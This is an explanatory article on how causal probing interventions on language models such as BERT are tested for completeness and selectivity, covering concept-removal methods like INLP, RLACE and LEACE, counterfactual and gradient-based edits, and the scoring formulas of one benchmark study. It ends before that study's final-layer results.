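# Benchmarks for the completeness and selectivity of causal probing interventions on language models

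## What causal probing does and why its interventions need testing

Causal probing tests which concepts a language model relies on to make a prediction. A researcher edits the model's internal representation of one concept, runs the rest of the model's computation, and compares the new prediction with the old one. Much of the work uses grammatical number (singular or plural) because English grammar makes it fairly clear how a model should use it. The comparison is informative only if the edit did what the researcher intended. Since 2024, several groups have published benchmarks that score the edits themselves.

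*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the sentence "The boy with the keys [MASK] the door", in which [MASK] hides a verb. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and that most early studies tested, gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of filling the gap. It should give "opens" a higher probability than "open", because the subject is "boy". The plural "keys" is a distractor, because a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would rank "open" higher.

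BERT processes the sentence in 12 layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of 768 numbers, called an activation, for each token (a word or a piece of one). If BERT encodes that the subject is singular, that information must be somewhere in these vectors.

### Reading a concept is easier than showing its use

A probe is a classifier trained to read a concept's value from activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, takes an activation h, computes a weighted sum θ·h + b, and converts the result into a probability that the subject is singular. The researcher fits the weights θ and the constant b on many labelled sentences and leaves BERT unchanged. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, found that a linear probe at the subject noun removes nearly all uncertainty about its number in every layer of BERT. At the masked verb, a probe can't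 recover the number before the first layer, because the mask is the same in every sentence, but by the middle layers it can recover the number almost fully.

A probe can read a property from a model even when that property could not have helped with the model's training task, so reading number from BERT does not show that BERT uses it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this with small sentence encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used an automatic parse to keep only training pairs with singular subjects, so subject number never varied and could not help with the task. Probes still read subject number from these encoders with 76 to 80% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, and did hardly better on encoders trained on an equal amount of unrestricted data. Some of the information came from the pretrained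 word vectors used to initialize the encoders. With random starting vectors, accuracy fell to between 67 and 71%, still well above chance.

These encoders were much simpler than BERT, but the inference has the same gap for any model. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) rank this as perhaps the most important problem with probing. A probe measures what can be predicted from an activation, but later layers may not use that information.

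### The experiment

Causal probing closes the gap by intervening. On the running sentence the procedure is:

1. Train a probe to read the subject's number from activations at one layer, for instance at the masked position.
2. Run BERT on the sentence up to that layer and use the probe to edit the activation, so that it no longer encodes a singular subject.
3. Put the edited activation back and let the remaining layers complete the forward pass, the computation from input to output.
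4. Compare the probabilities of "opens" and "open" with those from an undisturbed run.

If the preference for "opens" shrinks or reverses, BERT was using something the edit changed. Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues (2021) followed this protocol in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*, using sentences like "The skater that the officers love is happy". They masked the verb, edited the activation at the mask, and repeated the experiment for each layer.

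The results can differ sharply from what a probe alone would suggest. When Lasri and colleagues erased grammatical number at the subject noun, BERT's accuracy in choosing the verb form fell by about 30 percentage points in the early layers and 4 points at layer 8, but did not fall in layers 9 to 12. Yet a probe can detect number at the noun just as easily in the last layers as in the first. When they erased number at the masked verb instead, accuracy barely fell up to layer 8, but it fell by 9 points at layer 9 and by 23 to 33 points in the last three layers. BERT had apparently finished transferring number from the noun to the masked verb by about layer 8, and no longer used the copy at the noun. A failed edit could also explain the lack of effect at the noun in later layers, but not why the effect appears at the masked verb just as it fades at the noun.

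### Three kinds of edit

Step 2 does not specify what the activation should encode afterwards. Suppose the probe's weighted sum for the example sentence is 4, which corresponds to a 98% probability that the subject is singular.

Concept removal aims to erase all information about number. In the linear case, the researcher subtracts the activation's component along θ, which brings the sum to 0 and the probability to 50% (taking b as 0). One subtraction is rarely enough, because a newly trained probe can often detect number along another direction. Researchers therefore usually train a probe, remove its direction, and repeat until no linear probe predicts number better than chance. For nouns in BERT, Lasri and colleagues had to remove between 17 and 70 directions, depending on the layer.

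A counterfactual intervention changes the concept to another value. It would push the sum from 4 to, say, −4, so that the activation encodes a plural subject, and BERT should now prefer "open". Canby and colleagues point out that this edit has a natural counterpart in language, since one can write "boys" for "boy". Removal has no such counterpart, because English has no nouns without number. The nearest thing is a word like "sheep", whose form doesn't show whether it is singular or plural. We therefore can't test a removal by comparing its effect with how BERT behaves on a subject without number.

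An interchange intervention is a counterfactual intervention that takes the new value from a real run of the model. The researcher runs BERT on "The boys with the keys [MASK] the door", records the activation at the chosen layer and position, and copies part of it into the run on the original sentence. The difficult choice is how much to copy. Copying the whole activation would do little harm here, because the two sentences differ only in the subject's number. If the second sentence were "The girls near the gate [MASK] the window", copying the whole activation would also bring over information about the girls, the gate and the window. Canby and colleagues note that methods for interchange interventions learn from matched pairs like the first, whereas edits based on probes need only labelled sentences.

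### How a faulty edit misleads

Whether any of these edits supports a conclusion depends on its completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how fully the edit changed or erased the targeted concept, and selectivity is how far it left other concepts unchanged. Either is trivial to achieve alone. An edit that does nothing is perfectly selective, and one that overwrites the whole activation with zeros erases the targeted concept along with everything else. In this literature, "selectivity" can also mean how much better a method does on a real task than on one with arbitrary labels, a usage that goes back to Hewitt and Liang (2019).

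An incomplete edit tends to hide a concept's role. Suppose BERT encodes the number of "boy" along five directions and the edit erases three. Later layers use the other two, BERT still gives "opens" the higher probability, and the researcher reports that subject number plays no part at this layer. Lasri and colleagues ran a check that comes close to this case. At the subject noun, they erased the directions that encode number in verbs. BERT's accuracy did not fall, because BERT encodes number differently in nouns and verbs. A researcher who had trained a probe only on verbs, and assumed that nouns share the same encoding, would have concluded that BERT does not use the subject's number.

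The same doubt applies to results cited as evidence that a model does not use a property. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) found that a probe could predict whether a word begins a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the more common answer. After they removed this information from BERT's last layer, its word-prediction accuracy was 94.21%, compared with 94.00% before. With the word masked, accuracy fell from 57.71% to 56.89%. They read this as a sign that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at that layer, and they may be right. But their method removes only information that a linear probe can detect. If BERT also encodes the boundaries nonlinearly, these results are much weaker evidence that it does not use them.

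An unselective edit usually causes the opposite error, making the model appear to use a concept that it ignores. Suppose a researcher tests whether "keys" influences the verb by erasing information about the number of "keys" at the masked position. If the edit also damages information about the number of "boy", BERT loses its preference for "opens". The researcher then concludes that BERT uses the nearest noun, when theRESULT actually came from the damage to information about the subject.

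Elazar and colleagues ran into a version of this problem with dependency labels, which record a word's grammatical role in its sentence. Removing them cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94% to 7%. This drop is not strong evidence that BERT depends on the labels, because the edit removed 738 directions from a space of 768 dimensions, and removing as many random directions cut accuracy to 12%. They then gave the damaged model the correct labels and retrained the part that comes after the edit. Accuracy recovered only to 74%, so the edit must have removed other information too. For coarse parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), where the edit removed 264 directions, the same repair restored accuracy completely. The part-of-speech result therefore deserves more trust, which the drop in accuracy alone would not have shown.

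### Why completeness and selectivity may conflict

Davies and Khakzar argue that a stronger edit can be more complete but less selective. An edit confined to a few linear directions cannot change information that the model stores nonlinearly, so it may be incomplete. They cite the finding of Elazar and colleagues that a new probe can often recover a removed property from a later layer. Nonlinear methods search for any change to the activation that alters the output of a flexible probe. They can change more of the concept's representation, but they may also disturb other concepts, and they come with fewer theoretical guarantees about such side effects. When the prediction then changes, the researcher cannot easily tell whether the edit to the targeted concept or the disturbance to other concepts was responsible.

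Davies and Khakzar draw here on a mathematical result from *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (Zhao, Dan and colleagues, 2020), which studied representations that should keep all information about one attribute, Y, and none about another, A. The paper showed that such a representation need not exist when Y and A are statistically dependent. If the representation Z determines Y exactly, it reveals at least as much about A as Y does, and Y reveals something about A. In symbols, I(A;Z) ≥ I(A;Y) > 0, where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another.

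In ordinary text, the subject's grammatical number is correlated with that of nearby nouns. Canby and colleagues tested on Wikipedia sentences, and by their counts, when a noun comes directly before the gap, it is plural about twice as often after a plural subject as after a singular one. An edit that erased every clue to the subject's number would therefore have to damage information about the number of "keys" too. A probe trained on such text can also gain a little accuracy by giving some weight to the nearby noun, and an edit built from that probe will then change both numbers.

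The theorem applies only to erasure. A counterfactual intervention that swaps singular and plural keeps the information and reverses its sign, so the inequality does not prevent it from being both complete and selective. Davies and Khakzar say only that more powerful edits *may* do more damage, so one has to measure how much damage a given method does.

### Two ways to score an edit

The probe that guided an edit cannot be used to test it. In the example above, removal brought that probe to 50% by construction, regardless of what information remained in the rest of the activation. Canby and colleagues therefore train a separate classifier, a validation probe, on sentences that the editing probe never saw. They apply it to the edited activation instead of running the rest of BERT. After an edit from singular to plural, a validation probe for the subject's number should predict "plural", and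 one for the grammatical number of "keys" should give the same prediction as before.

This kind of score tests the edit without assuming anything about how the model uses the concept. Its weakness is that a validation probe may read information the model never uses, which is the same problem that motivated causal probing. Lasri and colleagues distinguish a functional encoding, which the model relies on, from a spurious one, which a probe can read but the model ignores. An experimenter would want an edit that changes only the functional encoding, but that edit would score as incomplete if the validation probe reads the spurious one.

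The alternative is to score the edit by its effect on the model's output. If the edit changes the subject to plural, the score is how often BERT switches to "open" while predictions that depend on other concepts stay the same. Only encodings that the model uses can affect this score. But if BERT does not switch, the edit may have failed, or BERT may not use the subject's number at that point, and the output does not distinguish the two. Lasri and colleagues reduce the ambiguity by requiring a task that no model can solve without the concept, and a model that solves it. BERT on verb agreement comes close to meeting both conditions, as it chose the correct form in 98.62% of the test sentences of Canby and colleagues. This is good evidence that BERT uses the subject's number somewhere, but it does not show at which layer or position. A low output-based score at any one place can therefore still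 mean either that the edit failed or that BERT does not use the number there.

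## The objections to concept removal and the assumptions they attack

Most published criticism of causal probing concerns linear concept removal. Critics object that these edits destroy too much information and also leave too much behind. The same edit can do both because of how the methods choose which directions to delete.

### Two ways to choose the directions

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) is the cycle of training a probe, removing its direction and training another. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar et al., 2020) introduced it mainly to remove gender bias from text representations. For a concept with two values, each round replaces every activation h with h − (θ·h / θ·θ) θ, where θ is the latest probe's weight vector. The result lies in the nullspace of θ, the set of vectors whose dot product with θ is zero.

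Each new direction θ is at right angles to all earlier ones, so n rounds delete n dimensions. Removing a concept with many values deletes more dimensions. Elazar and colleagues deleted one direction per label in each round, so removing the 41 dependency labels deleted nearly all of BERT's dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe, an older system that gives each word one fixed vector. At first, a linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly. After 35 rounds of INLP, its accuracy was 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%, as they expected.

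In each round, INLP deletes the direction that best predicts the concept. That need not be the direction whose removal hurts prediction most, so INLP may delete far more dimensions than necessary. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, instead treated removal as a game between two players. One chooses a projection P that deletes k directions, and the other chooses a linear classifier θ that tries to read the concept from what is left:

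min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label, and ℓ the classifier's prediction error. The researcher sets k as small as possible. Projections are hard to search over because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. The method, RLACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), therefore also allows averages of projections. It alternates small updates to the classifier and the projection, and in practice ends up close to a proper projection.

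RLACE had to delete far fewer directions than INLP to hide gender from a linear classifier. On BERT's representations of short biographies, the classifier initially identified the person's gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with RLACE reduced this to 52.5%, about chance, while one round of INLP left it at 99.0%. INLP needed about 100 directions for the same result, and by then the accuracy of a classifier for the person's profession had fallen from 79.1% to 71.9%. With RLACE it was 78.9%. Ravfogel and colleagues retrained the profession classifiers after the edit, so these scores measure how well a new classifier can recover profession from the edited representations.

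Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, used an even simpler method, deleting only the direction from the average activation for one value of the concept to the average for the other. This protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the similarities between other words less.

### What a perfect linear edit guarantees

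Belrose and colleagues (2023) explained in *LEACE* why deleting one direction can be enough. They proved that no linear predictor can achieve a lower error than a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if the average activation is the same for every value of the concept. Convex losses include cross-entropy, which is used to train most probes. Equivalently, no coordinate of the activation covaries with the label. When the concept has two values, their averages differ along only one direction, so deleting that direction makes the averages equal.

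Their method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), meets this condition. Among all edits that do so with a matrix multiplication and a constant shift, it moves the activations least, measured by average squared distance. LEACE first rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated, then deletes the directions that covary with the label and reverses the rescaling. It needs no training, only averages and covariances from labelled data.

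The guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that blocking all of them would also destroy other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, an activation could hold the concept in encrypted form.

Even the smallest edit may not be selective, because LEACE must remove everything that covaries with the label, including the parts that belong to other concepts. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the target is several numbers instead of one label. Other features covary only slightly with the target, yet exact LEACE sets the whole vector to zero.

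LEACE made it possible to check how far earlier findings depended on INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated Elazar and colleagues' amnesic probing experiment on coarse parts of speech, editing one BERT layer at a time. Twenty rounds of INLP deleted 360 dimensions and still left some of the information readable by linear classifiers, while LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. The damage to word prediction peaked at layer 6 with INLP, but with LEACE it was small before layer 8 and peaked at layer 11. The experiment was meant to show where BERT uses parts of speech, and its result depends on which method is used.

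A second comparison used two methods that both block linear classifiers completely. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information at every layer of LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text with LEACE, and to 3.24 with an earlier method, spectral attribute removal. Predicting each token from its frequency alone gives a lower error (2.90) than the earlier method did. Deleting random directions had no effect. They attribute the gap to other useful information that spectral attribute removal destroyed. Anyone who had used only that method would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

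### A two-concept example

A toy case shows how one edit can be both unselective and incomplete. Suppose an activation has just two coordinates, each +1 for singular or −1 for plural. The first encodes the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the second encodes that of the nearby noun ("keys"). Suppose also that the two nouns agree in number in 87.5% of the training sentences.

The average activation is then (1, 0.75) for singular subjects and (−1, −0.75) for plural ones. A probe that points from the plural average to the singular one has the direction (0.8, 0.6) when scaled to length 1, so it gives the nearby noun a weight of 0.6.

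To delete this direction from (1, 1), we compute the weighted sum, 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, and subtract 1.4 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.12, 0.84). This leaves (−0.12, 0.16). After the same treatment, all four activations lie on a single line, which runs in the direction (−0.6, 0.8):

| Subject | Nearby noun | Before | After | Position on the line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| singular | singular | (1, 1) | (−0.12, 0.16) | 0.2 |
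| singular | plural | (1, −1) | (0.84, −1.12) | −1.4 |
| plural | singular | (−1, 1) | (−0.84, 1.12) | 1.4 |
| plural | plural | (−1, −1) | (0.12, −0.16) | −0.2 |

This edit perfectly meets the standard of Belrose and colleagues because the average position is 0 for both singular and plural subjects. For singular subjects, the calculation is 0.875 × 0.2 + 0.125 × (−1.4) = 0.

But the edit has damaged the second concept. The second coordinate used to be +1 for every singular nearby noun. Now it is 0.16 if the subject is singular and 1.12 if the subject is plural. If a later layer treats the nearby noun as singular only when this coordinate exceeds 0.5, it will be wrong whenever both nouns are singular, which is the most common case for a singular nearby noun.

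The subject's number can still be recovered from the position on the line. From left to right, the subjects are singular (−1.4), plural (−0.2), singular (0.2) and plural (1.4). Cut-offs at −0.8, 0 and 0.8 separate singular from plural every time, and even a small neural network can learn three cut-offs.

The other methods do no better on this data. LEACE sets the first coordinate to zero, but it also moves the second coordinate to 0.25, −1.75, 1.75 and −0.25 for the four rows of the table, so the same kind of reader still works. If INLP's probe minimizes squared error, it puts all its weight on the first coordinate, which predicts the subject's number exactly, so the first round deletes only what it should. But the nearby noun still predicts the subject's number with 87.5% accuracy, so INLP runs a second round, which deletes the nearby noun too and leaves nothing in the representation.

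All of this comes from the correlation in the training data. If the two nouns agreed in only half the sentences, each of these methods would delete the first coordinate and leave the second unchanged.

### When a probe uses a concept it doesn't need

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe for one concept may also use a second concept, even when the first is enough for perfect accuracy. They assumed the best possible conditions, in which the two concepts occupy separate coordinates and the target concept's own coordinates predict its label perfectly. Their proof concerns probes trained to maximize the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Probes trained with the usual logistic loss approach the maximum-margin solution if training goes on long enough.

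Such a probe will use the second concept if that concept predicts the label correctly on the hardest examples, the ones closest to the boundary. This happens in the toy case if the disagreeing activations move out to (2, −1) and (−2, 1) while the agreeing ones stay at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A probe with direction (1, 0) then classifies everything correctly with a margin of 1, and one with direction (0.89, 0.45) does so with a margin of 1.34. Training therefore favors the second probe, although it is no more accurate.

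Kumar and colleagues worked out that this makes INLP's first projection mix the two concepts or, in an extreme case, delete the wrong one. Later projections cannot undo the damage, and they keep shrinking the activation, which can eventually reach zero. Mixing can also reverse a concept's value. For example, removing the slanted direction (0.8, 0.6) moves an activation from (1, 0.5) to (0.12, −0.16), which flips the output of a classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate.

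The theorem depends on simplifying assumptions, so the paper also tests INLP on trained classifiers. Each classifier was trained only on examples that shared one value of a concept, so it had no reason to use the concept. Removing the concept should therefore not affect the classifier. This design is useful for checking any removal method.

One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicts another, and the unused concept was the presence of negation words such as "nobody" and "never". INLP reduced this classifier to guessing at every nonzero level of correlation between the concept and the task. In two tasks on Twitter posts, with the writer's gender or race as the unused concept, accuracy fell below 60%. In a fourth task, on synthetic text, the classifier looked for number words and the unused concept was sentence length. Accuracy eventually fell to chance even without a correlation,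 though it fell faster when the correlation was stronger. This suggests running INLP for too many rounds is harmful in itself.

Stopping the removal early did not solve the problem. On the synthetic text with an 80% correlation, Kumar and colleagues examined the round where accuracy began to drop. Changing a sentence's length now shifted the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the removal. The classifier had ignored length, and the removal made it sensitive to length. Amnesic probing counts a drop in accuracy as evidence that a classifier uses the removed concept. By that test, all four classifiers would have appeared to rely on concepts they had never used.

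### Do the controls in amnesic probing catch this?

Elazar and colleagues anticipated side effects and used two controls meant to detect them. One deletes random directions, and the other supplies the correct labels before retraining the output layer.

Both controls support the finding that BERT uses named-entity labels, which mark words as parts of names. Removing these labels meant removing 133 directions and lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 83.1%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 92.6%. When the labels were supplied, accuracy rose to 96.1%. Removing fine-grained parts of speech meant removing 585 directions and lowered accuracy to 12.3%. Removing random directions lowered it to 56.5%, so the number of directions explains perhaps half of the drop.

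The random control measures the harm done by deleting that many dimensions. It can't detect the problem that Kumar and colleagues describe, because a random direction in a 768-dimensional space will seldom line up with a correlated concept, while a probe tends to use directions that do.

The second control suits the task better because, in the toy case, telling the model the subject's number would not restore the nearby noun's number. But this control is too easy to pass. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that the model may use the supplied label to compensate for losing something else. Retraining with supplied labels also raised accuracy 3 to 4 points above the original when nothing had been removed. The 96.1% figure should therefore be compared with about 97 or 98%, and the recovery for named entities may not be quite complete.

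### What survives a linear edit

The second objection is that nonlinear classifiers can still recover the concept after it has been removed. When Ravfogel and colleagues used RLACE to remove gender from GloVe vectors, the accuracy of linear classifiers dropped to chance, but nonlinear classifiers still predicted gender with over 90% accuracy.

Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, studied nonlinear removal using kernel classifiers, which apply a linear classifier to a much larger set of features computed from the activation, such as products of its coordinates. After linear removal, these classifiers still identified gender in GloVe and BERT representations with over 99% accuracy. They then played the RLACE game in the larger feature space and trained a network to translate the result back into ordinary vectors. This blocked classifiers that used the same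 kernel, but classifiers with a different kernel could recover the concept. They considered complete nonlinear removal an open problem. *Shielded Representations* (2023) instead moves each activation along the gradient of a nonlinear probe. This avoids the loss of dimensions in INLP, but the edit still depends on what one particular probe has learned.

Whether a nonlinear classifier can recover a removed concept matters because the layers after the edit are nonlinear. Even one nonlinear step can be enough to recover it. Belrose and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Ravfogel and colleagues that when a multiclass classifier converts its linear scores into probabilities, those probabilities can leak the removed concept to a second classifier placed on top.

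However, a new classifier can only show that someone could recover the concept. BERT's later layers learned to process unedited activations and may be unable to use what an edit leaves behind. Elazar and colleagues came closer to testing whether they can. They removed coarse parts of speech from one BERT layer, let the unchanged later layers run, and trained new linear probes on those layers' outputs. When the words were visible to BERT, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy after removal from any of the first seven layers, and 17 to 46 points after removal from higher layers.

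So BERT's early and middle layers can make a removed concept linearly readable again without retraining. Part of the information may have come from the special tokens that BERT adds to every input, which the edit did not change. The source matters little to an experimenter, because later layers had access to the concept either way. That access does not show that BERT used the concept for its prediction.

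### How far the objections reach

Canby and colleagues argue that these results are less relevant to causal probing than they seem. First, the critics studied whether a model could be fine-tuned to use the concept after its removal. That matters for someone who wants to keep a hiring tool from learning to use gender, but causal probing is used to study what an existing model already does, with the model frozen throughout. Second, the critics examined only linear concept removal, leaving open whether nonlinear or counterfactual interventions have the same faults.

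The first point applies well to the kernel classifiers, which Ravfogel and colleagues trained from scratch on edited vectors. It applies less well to the main INLP experiments by Kumar and colleagues, who kept the classifier frozen and still saw its accuracy fall sharply. Elazar and colleagues also kept BERT frozen when they found that later layers recovered part-of-speech information.

The second point is stronger. Kumar and colleagues only conjecture that every method based on probes will fail in similar ways. Beyond INLP, they tested just one other approach, which retrains the model against a probe and so is of no use for studying an existing model. Still, their argument about slanted probes also applies to counterfactual interventions. In the toy case, suppose the researcher reverses the sign of the weighted sum, from 1.4 to −1.4, to change the subject from singular to plural. The activation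 moves from (1, 1) to (−1.24, −0.68), which makes the nearby noun plural too.

Leftover information may be less of a problem for counterfactual interventions. After a removal, later layers can use only what remains of the concept, so even a faint trace of "singular" could determine the verb form. A counterfactual edit also adds a clear signal for "plural", which could outweigh that trace. This is a reason to expect counterfactual interventions to work better, but how much better depends on the model and has to be measured.

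### Five assumptions

To conclude from an edit that a model uses a concept, or does not, a researcher has to assume the following:

1. The probe's direction carries only the target concept. If it doesn't, both removal and counterfactual edits will change other concepts as well.
2. A linear edit suffices. This can hold even when a nonlinear classifier is able to read the concept afterwards, provided that the model itself reads the concept only linearly.
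3. Nothing usable remains. The second assumption concerns the form in which the edited activation stores the concept. This one also covers copies elsewhere, for example at other token positions, from which later layers could restore it.
4. What a probe can decode is what the model uses. Otherwise an edit guided by a probe may change only what Lasri and colleagues call a spurious encoding, and miss the functional one.
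5. The edited activation is one that the model could meaningfully have. In the toy case, removal moves the most common activation from (1, 1) to a point near zero, where no sentence would put it. If the model's prediction changes, it may be reacting to an unfamiliar input and not to the absence of the concept.

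## Scoring interventions with separate probes: the BERT agreement study

Canby and colleagues built a benchmark whose selectivity score directly tests the first of these assumptions and whose completeness score partly tests the next two. Completeness covers only the edited activation, so copies of the concept at other tokens don't affect it.

The study's conclusions changed between versions. The early versions covered only BERT. *Measuring the Reliability of Causal Probing Methods*, a 2024 workshop paper by Canby, Davies and colleagues, concluded that removal may not be an effective approach to causal probing. Its subtitle includes the phrase "the Plight of Nullifying Interventions", where "nullifying" means removal. Canby and colleagues published the final version at the IJCNLP-AACL conference in December 2025, adding GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a family of open models made for research.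 Its abstract omits the conclusion about removal and mainly claims that nonlinear interventions are almost always more reliable than linear ones.

### The sentences and the probes

Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg collected more than a million sentences from Wikipedia in 2016, and Canby and colleagues kept those for which BERT's vocabulary contains both the singular and the plural form of the verb. They mask the verb and edit the activation at the mask. The concept to change is the number of the subject ("boy"), and the concept to preserve is the number of the noun just before the mask ("keys"), if that noun is the object of a preposition.

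The BERT agreement study used 40% of its sentences to train the probes that guide the edits, another 40% to train the validation probes, and the remaining 20%, about 305,000 sentences, for testing. Completeness can be measured on the whole test set, but selectivity can be measured only on sentences with a suitable noun before the gap, which are about 17% of the total, or about 50,000 test sentences.

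A validation probe must not mix the two concepts, as the probes in Kumar and colleagues' study did. Canby and colleagues therefore trained their validation probes on a random subset of sentences in which the subject's number gives no information about the nearby noun's number. They kept the overall proportions, so most subjects and most nearby nouns in the subset are still singular. They describe this step only for the validation probes. The probes that guide the edits were presumably trained on text with the natural correlation, as they would be in most experiments.

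For each layer and concept, the researchers tried linear probes and small neural networks with one to three hidden layers, and kept whichever was most accurate on held-out sentences. In the final layer, the validation probes identified the subject's number with 97.3% accuracy and the nearby noun's with 94.4%.

These accuracies hold for unedited activations. To score an edit, Canby and colleagues must also treat the probability that a validation probe gives to "singular" as the degree to which the edited activation encodes it. This step matters a great deal for removal.

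### From probabilities to scores

All the scores use total variation distance, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

δ(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(z) − Q(z)|

The sum runs over the values z that the concept can take. With two values, δ is the amount of probability that has moved from one to the other.

Ideally, after a counterfactual intervention, the validation probe assigns the new value a probability of 1. Completeness is 1 − δ(P̂, P\*), where δ is the distance between the probe's distribution after the edit, P̂, and the ideal distribution, P\*. For example, if the edit should turn a singular subject into a plural one and the probe then assigns "plural" a probability of 0.9, the distance is ½ (|0.9 − 1| + |0.1 − 0|) = 0.1, so completeness is 0.9.

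For removal, the ideal is a probe that finds all values equally likely. No distribution over k values can be further than 1 − 1/k from this ideal, so the formula rescales the distance to cover the full range from 0 to 1:

completeness = 1 − k/(k − 1) · δ(P̂, P\*)

If the probe gives (0.8, 0.2) after the edit, the distance from (0.5, 0.5) is 0.3. With k = 2, this distance is multiplied by 2, so completeness is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

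Selectivity uses the validation probe for the nearby noun and compares its distributions before and after the edit:

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before) / m

Here m is the largest possible distance from the probe's original output. If the probe output (0.9, 0.1) before the edit, the furthest it could move is to (0, 1), so m is 0.9. If it outputs (0.6, 0.4) after the edit, the distance is 0.3 and selectivity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67.

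Canby and colleagues average completeness C and selectivity S over the test sentences, then combine them into reliability, the harmonic mean 2CS/(C + S). The harmonic mean penalizes an edit that changes nothing. Such an edit has S = 1 and, if the validation probe is certain of the original value, C = 0, so its reliability is 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.5. In practice, probes are rarely completely certain. If the probe assigned the wrong value a probability of 3% on average, an edit that changes nothing would have a counterfactual reliability of about 0.06.

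### AlterRep: flipping what INLP deletes

Canby and colleagues compared two removal methods, INLP and RLACE, with four counterfactual ones. The only linear method among the four is AlterRep, which Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations*. It starts from INLP but keeps the directions that INLP would throw away:

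1. Run INLP and save the direction w of each classifier.
2. Split the activation h into the part that INLP would leave, hₙ, and one component along each saved direction.
3. Reverse every component that lies on the wrong side for the new value. Leave the others as they are.
4. Multiply the components by a constant α, which sets the strength of the edit, and add them back to hₙ.

If each w has length 1 and points towards "singular", the plural version of an activation is

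h′ = hₙ − α Σ |w·h| w

In the toy case, deleting the direction (0.8, 0.6) turned (1, 1) into (−0.12, 0.16). AlterRep with α = 1 fully reverses the component along that direction, giving (−1.24, −0.68). With α = 0.1, it gives about (−0.23, 0.08), which is close to what INLP alone would produce but slightly further towards "plural".

Before the edit in step 3, the components of a real activation needn't all indicate the same grammatical number. INLP's later classifiers are less accurate than its first, so the activation for a singular subject may well have some components on the plural side. After the edit, every saved classifier predicts the new value, so AlterRep may create an activation in which the evidence for "plural" is more uniform than in any real sentence.

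Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues had no score for selectivity, so they tried to ensure it through their choice of training data. They wanted to change whether BERT treats a word as part of a relative clause without affecting grammatical number. They therefore trained the classifiers only on sentences with past-tense verbs, which in English mostly have the same form for singular and plural subjects. They also used only eight directions, because an edit using all 768 would cover every dimension of the activation and not isolate any part of it.

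### Gradient-based interventions

The other three counterfactual methods attack a probe. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) adapts the idea from Kos, Fischer and Song's work on image generators. Kos and colleagues trained a probe to predict an image's class from a generator's internal representation. They then changed the representation slightly until the probe predicted another class, and the generator produced an image that resembled the new class. Davies and colleagues edit a language model's representation in the same way, and the layers after the edit take the place of the generator.

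Suppose the probe reads "singular" and the researcher wants "plural". The gradient of the probe's error on "plural", with respect to the activation, shows for each coordinate whether raising or lowering it would make the probe favor "plural" more. The simplest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), uses this information once:

h′ = h − ε · sign(∇ₕ L(probe(h), plural))

L is the probe's error and ε is the size of the step. The step uses only the sign of the gradient, so every coordinate with a nonzero gradient moves by ε, however little it affects the probe's output. In the toy case, with probe weights of (0.8, 0.6) and ε = 1.1, the step would move (1, 1) to (−0.1, −0.1). The nearby noun's coordinate shifts as far as the subject's, although its weight in the linear probe is smaller.

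Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps. It recomputes the gradient after each one and pulls back any coordinate that has moved more than ε from its starting value. Canby and colleagues used 40 steps. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including a version of PGD that adjusts its step size and a random search that doesn't use gradients.

In these attacks, only the limit ε protects other concepts. The error that the attack minimizes does not include the nearby noun, so without a limit the attack could move an activation anywhere that the probe classifies as "plural". An earlier paper, *What if This Modified That?* (Tucker, Qian and Levy, 2021), used gradient descent to change the sentence structure that a probe decoded from an activation. The paper noted that an edit which changes the probe's output but not the model's is also informative, because it suggests that the probe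 and the model use the activation differently.

Davies and colleagues see the main advantage of gradient-based interventions as their ability to attack any probe that has a gradient, whereas INLP and RLACE need linear classifiers. A researcher could attack a linear probe and a neural network probe at the same layer and compare the effects to learn how the model encodes the concept. In the benchmark, Canby and colleagues attack only neural network probes.

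### Results in the final layer

Each method has a setting that controls its strength: ε for the attacks, α for AlterRep, and the number of deleted directions for INLP and RLACE. Canby and colleagues tried many values of each, including 29 values of ε from 0.005 to 5 and up to 40 deleted directions. For BERT's final layer, these are the scores at the setting that gave each method its highest reliability:

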